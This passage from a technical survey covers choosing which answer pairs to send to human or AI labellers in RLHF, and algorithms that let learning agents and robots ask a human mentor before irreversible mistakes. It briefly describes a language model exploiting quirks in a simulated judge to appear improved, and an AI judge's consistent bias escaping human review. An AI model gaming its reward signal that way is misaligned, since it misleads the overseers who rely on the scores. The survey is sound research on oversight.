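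|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 (average of three runs) | 56.1% | 59.6% | 59.7% | 59.3% |
| 3,500 (one run) | 54.9% | 58.7% | 61.6% | 63.5% |

Every setting beat choosing pairs at random. But guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the random baseline did slightly worse with more data, which suggests the results are very noisy. The language model had only 70 million parameters. Cercola and colleagues conclude that exploration becomes less useful as data accumulate, but a single run is weak evidence for that. They measured only the reward model's accuracy, so we don't know whether the language model's answers improved.

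### Querying the differences that matter

A reward model can be very uncertain about answers that the language model should never give. Resolving that uncertainty would take human time without improving the answers people receive.

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows how a plausible method can waste nearly all its queries. Suppose there are three possible answers, with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The method treats uncertain answers optimistically, and measures uncertainty relative to a fixed baseline that usually gives the good answer. If the first query happens to compare the two bad answers, their rewards relative to the good one remain unknown, so the method gives both high scores. It then draws both answers for the next query from its updated model, which almost always means comparing the two bad answers again,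 and this provides no information about how they compare with the good one.

Li and Yan prove that this can continue for up to e^(R/β)/2 rounds, where R is the highest possible reward and β is the weight of the penalty. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds. The probability of being stuck for that long is at least 16%.

Comparing every new answer with one from the reference model doesn't fully solve the problem. If the reference model mostly gives poor answers, the new answer nearly always wins, so a win doesn't show whether the new answer is excellent or only decent.

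Their solution is to compare an answer from the current version of the model with one from the previous version. The current version favours answers whose advantage over the previous version's is large or uncertain, so this comparison tests that advantage directly. The standard of comparison also rises as the model improves. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) uses the same kind of comparison for reinforcement learning in general. A second version of its method collects comparisons in batches, so that several people can answer at once.

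Regret here is the total shortfall from the best possible model over T rounds, counting both the reward and the penalty. Li and Yan prove that it grows no faster than

T^((β+1)/(β+2))

apart from other factors. With β = 0 this is the square root of T, and with β = 1 it is T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, the average shortfall per round would be proportional to 0.001 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. Earlier methods had a bound proportional to √T for any β, but multiplied by a factor that can grow exponentially with R/β. In Li and Yan's bound, the other factors grow only polynomially with R and the number of possible answers.

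That improves the theory, but it can't be used to set a label budget. A language model can write so many different answers that even a polynomial factor makes the bound too large to be useful. The theory also covers only a single, fixed request, and Li and Yan ran no experiments.

*Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) proposes a similar principle for recorded data in which people label rewards directly. The ideal labels reduce uncertainty about the situations that the best policy would encounter. Nobody knows the best policy in advance, so the paper's method, SURE, combines the reward model's uncertainty with an estimate of which situations lead to high rewards. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) puts more weight on coverage by encouraging the language model to explore kinds of answers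 that past comparisons have rarely included.

### Near-ties or large gaps

Two papers from 2026 give nearly opposite advice about which pairs of answers to ask people about. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun) recommends pairs that are nearly tied, while *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues) recommends pairs in which one answer is probably much better.

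Zhao and Jun want a reward model that picks the better answer in every pair. They estimate each score gap with a margin of error and query the pair with the largest value of

margin of error − size of the estimated gap

If this value is negative, the reward model already identifies the better answer, and the pair needs no more labels. DeltaUCB, one of Melikidze and colleagues' rules, instead selects the pair with the largest plausible gap for labeling. The next table applies both rules to three invented pairs.

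| Pair | Estimated gap | Margin of error | Margin minus gap | Largest plausible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

Zhao and Jun's rule queries B and DeltaUCB queries A, while a rule that considers only the margin of error queries C.

Zhao and Jun prove that their rule can need far fewer labels than one that only reduces uncertainty. Their example has d unrelated pairs, one with a small gap of ε and the rest with a gap of 1. The uncertainty rule spreads its labels almost evenly, so every pair gets about as many as the hardest one, and the total is proportional to d/ε². Their rule stops querying the easy pairs and needs d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and a smallest gap of 0.1, their rule needs 200 labels and the uncertainty rule needs 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

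They tested the rule on recorded human choices from Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless conversations, training a simple scoring layer on top of a frozen language model. Over 50 runs, it predicted held-out choices more accurately than five other rules, including random queries. They also used the trained reward models to pick the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 requests. Two larger reward models scored the chosen answers, and their rule came out ahead of all five others, although some differences were within the margin of error. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, also used a method that tends to produce close contests. It is based on a Swiss tournament, in which competitors with similar records meet, and it beat random pairs on small budgets.

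ActiveUltraFeedback starts from a more varied set of answers, with 30 language models from 12 families each writing one answer to every request. A reward model estimates each answer's score and the uncertainty in it, a rule selects one pair, and an AI judge labels the pair. The reward model then trains on the new labels before the next batch. Besides DeltaUCB, Melikidze and colleagues propose DRTS, which draws two plausible sets of scores and pairs the highest-scoring answer in one with the lowest-scoring answer in the other.

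They used the finished collections of labelled pairs in two separate tests. They trained a new reward model in one, and in the other they fine-tuned a language model with 8 billion parameters by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the labelled pairs, without a reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model.

| How the pair is chosen | Language model, average of four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
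|---|---|---|
| At random | +4.6 points | +27.8 points |
| Highest uncertainty (InfoMax) | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Two probably strong answers (DTS) | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| One small and one large Qwen model, no judge | +13.7 | +10.0 |
| DRTS | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | +12.0 | +33.9 |

Language models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen with DRTS or DeltaUCB were better than those trained on 60,000 pairs chosen at random or by the uncertainty rules, which is the basis for the claim that these methods need one-sixth of the data. The saving was smaller for reward models, which needed 40,000 pairs to match those trained on a complete collection without active selection.

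### Does the goal explain the disagreement?

If the disagreement were only about goals, uncertain or close pairs should produce the best reward models, and pairs with large gaps should produce the best language models. The table supports part of this, because it shows that a collection of pairs can be good for one purpose and poor for the other. InfoMax did worse than random pairs for the language model but slightly better for the reward model, although the second difference is just below the 2 points that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant. The pairs of Qwen models gave the best result for the language model and by far the worst for the reward model.

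Large gaps should help in DPO because every labelled pair is also a training example. With a true gap of 0.1, people pick the worse answer 47.5% of the time, so nearly half of the labels train the language model to prefer the worse answer. Even the correct labels help little, because the better answer is only slightly better. With a gap of 3, about 5% of the labels are wrong, and the correct ones teach the model to avoid a much worse answer.

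But the goal can't be the whole explanation, because DeltaUCB also produced the best reward model in the table. Liu, Shi and Sun's survey suggests another factor. For a simple reward model, the information in a comparison is proportional to

p × (1 − p) × (difference between the answers' features)²

where p is the probability that the first answer wins. The first part favours near-ties. It is 0.25 for an exact tie and 0.045 for a gap of 3, so the tie provides 5.5 times as much information if the features differ equally. If the features differ 2.4 times as much in the pair with the large gap, however, that pair is more informative. This is plausible when 30 very different models write the answers, but less so when both answers come from the same model.

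Zhao and Jun train only the last layer of the reward model, and their theory allows people to label the same pair repeatedly, so that the noise in a near-tie averages out. ActiveUltraFeedback labels each pair once. Neither study tested the other's rule. DTS, which often compares two strong answers, did badly in ActiveUltraFeedback, but this doesn't test Zhao and Jun's method because DTS doesn't look for close pairs whose order is still uncertain. The training method also matters, since random pairs and DTS did much better with two alternatives to DPO than with DPO itself, though only with large amounts of data.

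For an operator who trains a language model directly on labelled pairs, the evidence favours large gaps. If a separate reward model supplies the training signal, the operator can use one rule to choose pairs for labelling and another to choose pairs for training. Asghari and colleagues ask for labels on the most uncertain pair, then train the language model on that pair and on the pair with the highest and lowest scores among the 16 answers. The second pair needs no human label because the reward model scores it. They didn't test whether this division is better than using one kind of pair throughout, but it fits the evidence from both sides. Zhao and Jun leave open how a reward model's accuracy affects the language model that trains on it.

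### When the judge is another model

Few of these results come from people answering new queries. Asghari and colleagues simulate people with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human choices. Cercola and colleagues use PairRM, another reward model. In ActiveUltraFeedback, a large language model rates every answer from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the answer with the higher average is treated as the preferred one. Zhao and Jun use choices that people had made years earlier, but AI judges decide the results of their test with eight answers.

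Simulated judges can label hundreds of thousands of pairs consistently, which makes it possible to compare many rules. But Asghari and colleagues' simulator calculates a score for each answer and draws its choice from the Bradley-Terry formula, so the reward model's central assumption is true by construction. The same simulator also decides the final win rates, so a language model that learned to exploit a quirk in the simulator would appear to have improved.

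ActiveUltraFeedback is less exposed to this problem because only one of its four benchmarks for the language model, AlpacaEval 2, uses an AI judge. The other three test maths, following instructions and factual accuracy. On those three alone, DRTS improves scores by an average of 8.3 points and DeltaUCB by 6.7, compared with 3.6 for random pairs, so the advantage of large gaps doesn't depend on AlpacaEval 2.

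People can also be inconsistent in ways that the formula doesn't allow for. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often answer preference questions without having a real opinion, or form one on the spot from the way the question is put. In two collections of human ratings, they found that the inconsistency leaned systematically in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgment about harmfulness for 18.6% of requests and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

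Such inconsistency could affect the dispute over near-ties. When two answers are almost equally good, a person's choice may depend on which one appears first or is longer. Most of the labels Zhao and Jun's rule requests would then reflect presentation rather than quality. Their recorded data contain some of this noise, but each pair has only one fixed label, so the experiment can't show how people would respond if asked about the same close pair repeatedly. Simulated judges also don't get tired, and they provide the immediate answers that an online method needs to update after every 64 comparisons.

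### Dividing comparisons between people and AI judges

Instead of replacing people altogether, a system can let an AI judge label most pairs and send the rest to people. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, do this in rounds:

1. A language model labels every pair.
2. A reward model trains on those labels and scores all the answers.
3. The distribution of scores shows which labels are probably wrong. For example, a label is suspicious if the answer it prefers scores lower than the one it rejects.
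4. People correct selected labels, and the reward model trains again on their corrections and the AI labels that appear to be right.

The experiments in *RLTHF* used GPT-4o as the AI judge and measured how often the final reward model picked the preferred answer in test pairs.

| Collection | AI labels only | With human labels added | Human labels, as a share of the full collection |
|---|---|---|---|
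| HH-RLHF (conversations) | 74.7% | 89.6% | 6% |
| TL;DR (summaries) | 78.8% | 88.0% | 7% |

This saves 93% to 94% of the human labels compared with having people label everything. However, the best results came from using only a quarter of each collection, and people labelled about one in four pairs within that quarter. An operator who has a small collection, or who has already discarded redundant pairs, will therefore probably need people to label much more than 6% of the pairs.

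*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) uses human labels to improve the AI judges. The judges receive nearly the same guidelines as the human annotators, along with up to eight example comparisons from a trusted set. One careful human label can then influence many AI labels, but so can a mistake in the trusted set.

Another approach estimates how reliable each judge is. Liu, Shi and Sun describe models that multiply the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula by the judge's reliability. With a gap of 1, a judge with a reliability of 2 picks the better answer 88% of the time, and one with a reliability of 0.5 does so 62% of the time. With a gap of 4, the less reliable judge is also right 88% of the time. If an AI judge behaved like this, a system could give it the easy pairs and ask people about the close ones that affect what the language model writes.

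But an AI judge can also make mistakes on pairs that aren't close. Suppose it always prefers summaries that sound certain, even when the report doesn't establish the cause. A reward model trained on its labels will learn the same preference and give those summaries much higher scores. The labels will then agree with the scores, so the routing rule in RLTHF won't send these pairs to people. As with a classifier's confident mistakes, people would find the problem only if they also checked a random sample of the pairs the rule didn't select.

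## Asking for help before an irreversible mistake

In the running example, people can correct every mistake. A misfiled report costs €10, and the operator can undo a bad update by restoring an old version. Suppose the organisation also lets a model use the reports to decide, after each stoppage, whether to restart the machine or keep it locked until an engineer arrives. If the model restarts a machine while a worker's arm is inside it, no number of good decisions afterwards will make up for the injury.

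### Why adding up errors isn't enough

In most theory about learning from a stream, an algorithm counts as good if its average error tends to zero. An algorithm that makes √T mistakes in T decisions meets this standard, but its total number of mistakes keeps growing. It makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 decisions (1%) and 1,000 in a million (0.1%). That is acceptable if the mistakes are misfiled reports, but not if they are crushed arms.

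If a single disaster ends everything, what matters is the chance of getting through every decision without one:

chance of no disaster = (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − r_T)

Here r₁ to r_T are the risks at each decision, assuming nothing has gone wrong earlier. The table shows how quickly small risks build up.

| Risk per decision | After 100 decisions | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
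| 1% | 36.6% | 0.004% | almost 0 |
| 0.1% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

If each decision carries a 0.1% risk of an irreversible mistake, a model has only about a 37% chance of making 1,000 decisions without one. A model that makes more decisions needs a lower risk at each one, so the total risk has to tend to zero, not just the average risk per decision.

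The earlier rule for pricing labels still applies in principle. If an accident costs €10 million, a €4 expert reading is worth buying if it removes a risk of more than one in 2.5 million. But no classifier's confidence is accurate to one part in 2.5 million, and the model can't improve its estimate by trial and error, because the trials would cause the accidents.

### Why a learner may have to keep asking

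Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) develop a theory around this product in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. In each round, an agent receives an input and either chooses an action or queries a mentor. The mentor shows what they would do, and the agent does it. The agent never learns how risky an action was.

Regret here is the mentor's chance of getting through all the rounds minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want both the regret and the share of rounds with a query to tend to zero as the number of rounds grows. They assume "local generalisation", which means that copying what the mentor did on a similar input changes the risk by at most

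L × distance between the two inputs

where L is a constant.

Even with this assumption, they prove that in the worst case an agent whose share of queries tends to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, although the mentor would never cause one. The proof constructs a hard case:

1. The inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the range splits into many equal sections. In each section one of two actions is safe, and which one it is has nothing to do with the other sections.
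2. An answer from the mentor therefore helps only within its own section. If there are far more sections than queries, the agent has to guess in most of them.
3. The wrong action has no risk at the edges of a section. In the middle its risk is L divided by twice the number of sections, which is as much as local generalisation allows.
4. The number of sections is much larger than the number of queries but much smaller than the number of rounds. Each wrong guess is then nearly harmless, but there are enough of them to add up to a disaster.

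With a million rounds, 1,000 queries, 10,000 sections and L = 1, at least 9,000 sections never receive a query. The agent therefore guesses wrong about 450,000 times, with an average 0.0025% risk of an irreversible mistake each time. Its chance of finishing without one is about one in 77,000.

This is a worst case, in which the safe action switches back and forth more and more often as the number of rounds grows. Plaut and colleagues also show that the agent can succeed if the mentor's behaviour follows a learnable pattern. The agent has to know a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and that class must have a finite VC dimension, the measure of flexibility mentioned with SimATTA. For example, the class of all policies of the form "restart if the temperature is below some cut-off" has a VC dimension of 1. The inputs also mustn't be too concentrated in small regions. If an adversary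 can choose every input exactly, the class needs a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter requirement.

### The distance trigger

The successful algorithm combines ordinary learning with a trigger based on distance:

1. It keeps a list of candidate policies and gives more weight to those that have agreed with the mentor.
2. In a small, random share of rounds, it queries the mentor to update these weights.
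3. For each input, it picks a policy according to the weights and looks up the action which that policy proposes.
4. It finds the nearest stored input on which the mentor chose the same action. If the distance is above a threshold, it queries the mentor and stores the answer. Otherwise it can follow the proposal.

Suppose the only input is a machine's temperature, and the threshold for asking is 5 degrees. The mentor has restarted machines at 60°C and 64°C and kept one locked at 80°C. At 66°C, the agent can restart the machine without asking, because the nearest restart is 2 degrees away. At 78°C, proposing a restart triggers a query, because the nearest restart is 14 degrees away. The case at 80°C is closer, but the mentor kept that machine locked. That case would let the agent keep a machine locked at 78°C without asking.

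The algorithm's learning limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and its trigger limits how dangerous each one can be. If each degree of difference adds at most 0.01 percentage points of risk, a mistake within the 5-degree threshold adds at most 0.05 points.

An agent that will run longer needs a tighter threshold. The next table shows the bounds for a single input dimension, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

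| Rounds | Mistakes | Added risk per mistake | Total added risk | Share of rounds with a query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 10% | 32% |
| 1 million | 100 | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 3% |

The agent still makes more mistakes the longer it runs, but the risk of each one falls faster than their number rises.

### When actions change what happens next

An agent that keeps every machine locked avoids accidents but does no useful work. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to agents that must also earn rewards, in environments where an action can permanently change which situations the agent faces later.

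Plaut and colleagues' "Heaven or Hell" example shows why this is hard. One action leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and a newcomer can't tell them apart. Some definitions of regret evaluate the agent only on the situations it reaches, so an agent in Hell incurs no regret there, because every action is equally bad. They instead start the mentor and the agent in the same place and compare their total rewards. Over 1,000 steps, a mentor in Heaven who earns 1 per step finishes 999 points ahead of an agent that earns nothing in Hell.

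The proof has three stages:

1. It starts with any good algorithm that sees the right answer after every round, and runs it on answers from a random share of rounds. The algorithm makes more mistakes, but the number stays under control.
2. It adds the distance trigger, which limits the harm from each mistake.
3. It shows that an algorithm that avoids catastrophe in this way also earns nearly as much as the mentor. If the agent's total added risk over T steps is at most R, it falls short of the mentor's rewards by at most (T + 1) × R.

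The third stage works because the agent never sees the risks, so the guarantee holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalisation, including one that counts ending up in a worse situation than the mentor would. If R tends to zero, the average shortfall per step does too.

The bounds depend heavily on the number of dimensions, n. The share of steps with a query falls with the number of steps, T, like T^(−1/(2n+2)). Ignoring the other factors, that share over a million steps is 3% with one dimension, 53% with ten and 93% with 100. Plaut and colleagues call this "only barely sublinear" for large n, and say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest starting with recorded examples from the mentor, so that queries don't have to cover the whole space.

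### A reliable mentor, a timely answer and a good measure of distance

Both guarantees compare the agent with the mentor, so they are only as good as the mentor. If each of an engineer's decisions carries a 0.1% risk of an irreversible mistake, an agent that copies the engineer perfectly has a 37% chance of making 1,000 decisions without one, even though its regret is zero. In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues write that high-stakes uses should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid uses for which no such mentor exists. The guarantees also require the mentor's policy to stay the same. If a new safety rule forbids restarts above 62°C, the agent will still find a stored restart at 64°C and go ahead without asking.

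The theory also assumes that the answer arrives before the agent acts. Late labels made some image classifiers worse, but when a mistake is irreversible, a late answer may be worthless. A system can allow for delay if it has a safe way to wait, such as keeping the machine locked, but a car on a motorway has no equally safe option.

The hardest assumption to check is that distance reflects danger. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray that measure 3 mm and 3.1 mm. They probably carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, a distance based on size alone will treat two very different cases as alike. Similarly, "the guard was closed" and "the guard was not closed" may be close together in a text embedding, although only one makes a restart safe. The agent doesn't need to know L or how to represent the inputs, but it needs exact distances under some representation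 for which local generalisation holds. Plaut and colleagues compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

### Robots that hand over control

Robotics researchers have tested similar rules in practice. A robot can learn a task by imitating an expert's recorded demonstrations, but a small error takes it into a situation the expert never entered, where its next error is likely to be larger. A 2011 method called DAgger addresses this by letting the robot act, asking the expert what they would have done in every situation it reached, and retraining on the answers. This requires a great many labels, and it doesn't stop the robot from crashing while it learns.

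*Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduces SafeDAgger, which adds a second network to predict whether the car's steering will differ too much from the expert's. If so, the expert takes over, and the car later trains on those moments. In a racing simulator, a car trained only on demonstrations drove perfectly when it could hand over control, which it did 7.11% of the time without traffic and 10.81% of the time with it. After three rounds of SafeDAgger training, the car also drove perfectly alone. The expert was a program that could take over instantly, whereas a human driver would need warning. Zhang and Cho report a similar trend when the network predicted the difference one second ahead.

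The difference between the robot's action and the expert's is an unreliable measure of danger. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) therefore also required a group of networks to agree before the robot could act. On a simulated pendulum, the agreement rule kept the robot near familiar situations, while the rule based only on the difference from the expert also let it act in dangerous ones where its action matched the expert's by chance.

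EnsembleDAgger treats unfamiliar situations as risky and familiar ones as safe. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that this fails at bottlenecks, where even the expert has to pass close to danger. A robot may have seen a hundred demonstrations of moving a fork towards someone's mouth and still have little room for error.

### Triggers for novelty and risk

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, use separate triggers for the two problems. Novelty is the variance of the actions that a group of networks proposes. Risk is

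1 − estimated chance of completing the task

where the estimate comes from another network and gives less credit for success that is further away. The robot asks for help if either value is above its threshold. The operator chooses a budget, such as 1% of time steps, and the method sets each threshold at the value that only 1% of past situations exceeded. The person keeps control until the robot would act much as they do and the risk has fallen below its past median. This stricter condition prevents control from switching back and forth.

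Hoque and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm that had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. With HG-DAgger, a person watches all the time and decides when to step in. The intervention figures in the table cover only successful training attempts.

| Method | Interventions per attempt | Human actions per attempt | Success alone | Success with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | – | – | 24 of 100 | – |
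| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 |
| LazyDAgger (longer interventions) | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 0.79 | 35.1 | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 0.99 | 7.8 | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |

ThriftyDAgger interrupted people less often than the other complete methods, but kept them busy for longer. It used more than twice as many human actions per attempt as HG-DAgger, so some of its higher success rate when working without help may come from learning from more human data. When help was available, removing the novelty trigger lowered the success rate much more than removing the risk trigger did. The two triggers fired on 1.15% and 0.79% of steps, so together they used nearly twice the 1% budget. An operator with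 a strict limit should divide the budget between them.

Reducing interruptions matters when one person supervises several robots. In one experiment, ten people each supervised three simulated arms while playing a card-matching game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average and the players found 33 pairs. LazyDAgger was the next best method in which the robot asks for help, with 5.1 tasks and 20.9 pairs. With HG-DAgger, the robots also completed 5.1 tasks, but people had no time for the game. Hoque and colleagues then trained a real surgical robot to route a cable around four pegs. After training with ThriftyDAgger, it succeeded without help in 12 of 15 attempts, compared with 10 after HG-DAgger and none after training on demonstrations alone.

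### Distance triggers and changing experts

In *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction*, Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2025) present CRSAIL, a practical variant of the distance trigger. The robot queries the expert when its situation is further than a set threshold from the fifth-nearest one the expert has labelled. They set this threshold once, using conformal prediction, when the robot has trained only on the expert's first demonstrations. At that point, about 93% to 95% of the situations it reaches would lead to a query. As the expert labels more situations, fewer new ones exceed the threshold, so queries become rarer.

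The next table compares the methods on three simulated tasks. The experts were trained programs, and each method had 25 runs per task.

| | CRSAIL | ThriftyDAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for a double pendulum, as a share of DAgger's | 3.4% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Labels for an arm that pushes an object | 28.3% | 64.5% | 54.2% |
| Labels for a one-legged hopping robot | 36.7% | 27.6% | 86.2% |
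| Runs that reached the expert's level | 74 of 75 | 61 of 75 | 72 of 75 |

The pushing task has 23 dimensions, and the theoretical bound for that many suggests querying the expert on most steps. CRSAIL needed far fewer queries, perhaps because a robot visits only a small part of the space. It did less well on the hopper, where the expert usually fell after a few hops, so being close to what the expert did was a poor sign of safety.

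CRSAIL needs fewer labels, but it can't prevent an accident because it asks the expert only after the attempt is over. Its threshold also determines the number of queries only approximately, since the robot changes as it learns.

An expert may change too. In Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, the robot puts an interval around each action it predicts and asks for help when the interval is wide. After each answer, it updates the interval's width:

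new width = old width + (γ/p) × (miss − α)

Here miss is 1 if the expert's action fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, α is the accepted share of misses, γ is the step size, and p is the probability of getting an answer at that moment. With α = 0.1, a miss widens the interval nine times as much as a hit narrows it. When the expert began wiping a surface in zigzags instead of straight lines, the robot's uncertainty rose, and it asked for more help than EnsembleDAgger did.

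This relaxes the assumption of a fixed mentor, but people sometimes have to step in unasked, because a confident robot won't otherwise detect that the expert has changed. The guarantee also covers only the average share of misses over a long run, so a robot could meet it and still miss when the mistake is irreversible.

*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) makes a related criticism of fixed thresholds on uncertainty. As the robot improves, these thresholds stop matching the moments when a person would step in. The paper instead trains the robot to imitate people's decisions to intervene. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) requires even less from people. They only stop a run when it becomes unsafe, though they still have to watch the runs to do this in time. The method uses these stops to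 estimate a region that covers the unsafe situations with a guaranteed probability.

### Asking after things start to go wrong

A trigger that depends on the robot's own uncertainty may need a new threshold after every update. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) avoids this with a separate model that estimates from camera images how much of the task is complete, from 0 to 1. The robot hands over control if progress falls steadily by at least 0.05 within 75 estimates, as when the robot drops an object, or if progress shows no upward trend over 225 estimates, as when the robot keeps missing a grasp.

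These settings were chosen in simulation and used unchanged on a real arm with four tasks. After two rounds of corrections, the arm's average success rate without help rose from 49% to 64%. The rate rose to 53% with ThriftyDAgger and 55% with Diff-DAgger, a method that uses the robot's uncertainty. Each task's success rate comes from 20 attempts, so one attempt changes it by 5 points.

They also measured the return on human effort:

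success rate with help / (1 + share of attempts with an intervention)

The score divides the success rate by one plus the share of attempts that got help, so 90% success with help in 40% of attempts gives 0.9/1.4, or 0.64. After two rounds, the average score was 0.66 for Reward-DAgger, 0.51 for ThriftyDAgger and 0.59 for Diff-DAgger. For this measurement on the real arm, a person judged whether the situation was still recoverable when the trigger fired, rather than completing the rescued attempt.

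Reward-DAgger is good at finding useful corrections, but it reacts only once a failure has begun, which is too late for an irreversible mistake such as restarting a machine on a worker's arm. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest adding a model that predicts the outcome of an action before the robot takes it.

None of these experiments shows that a robot is safe enough for such a job. ThriftyDAgger succeeded in all 20 assisted attempts on the ring task, but at 95% confidence its failure rate could still be as high as 14%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without a failure. Even at a 0.1% failure rate, a robot would have only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 attempts without failing.
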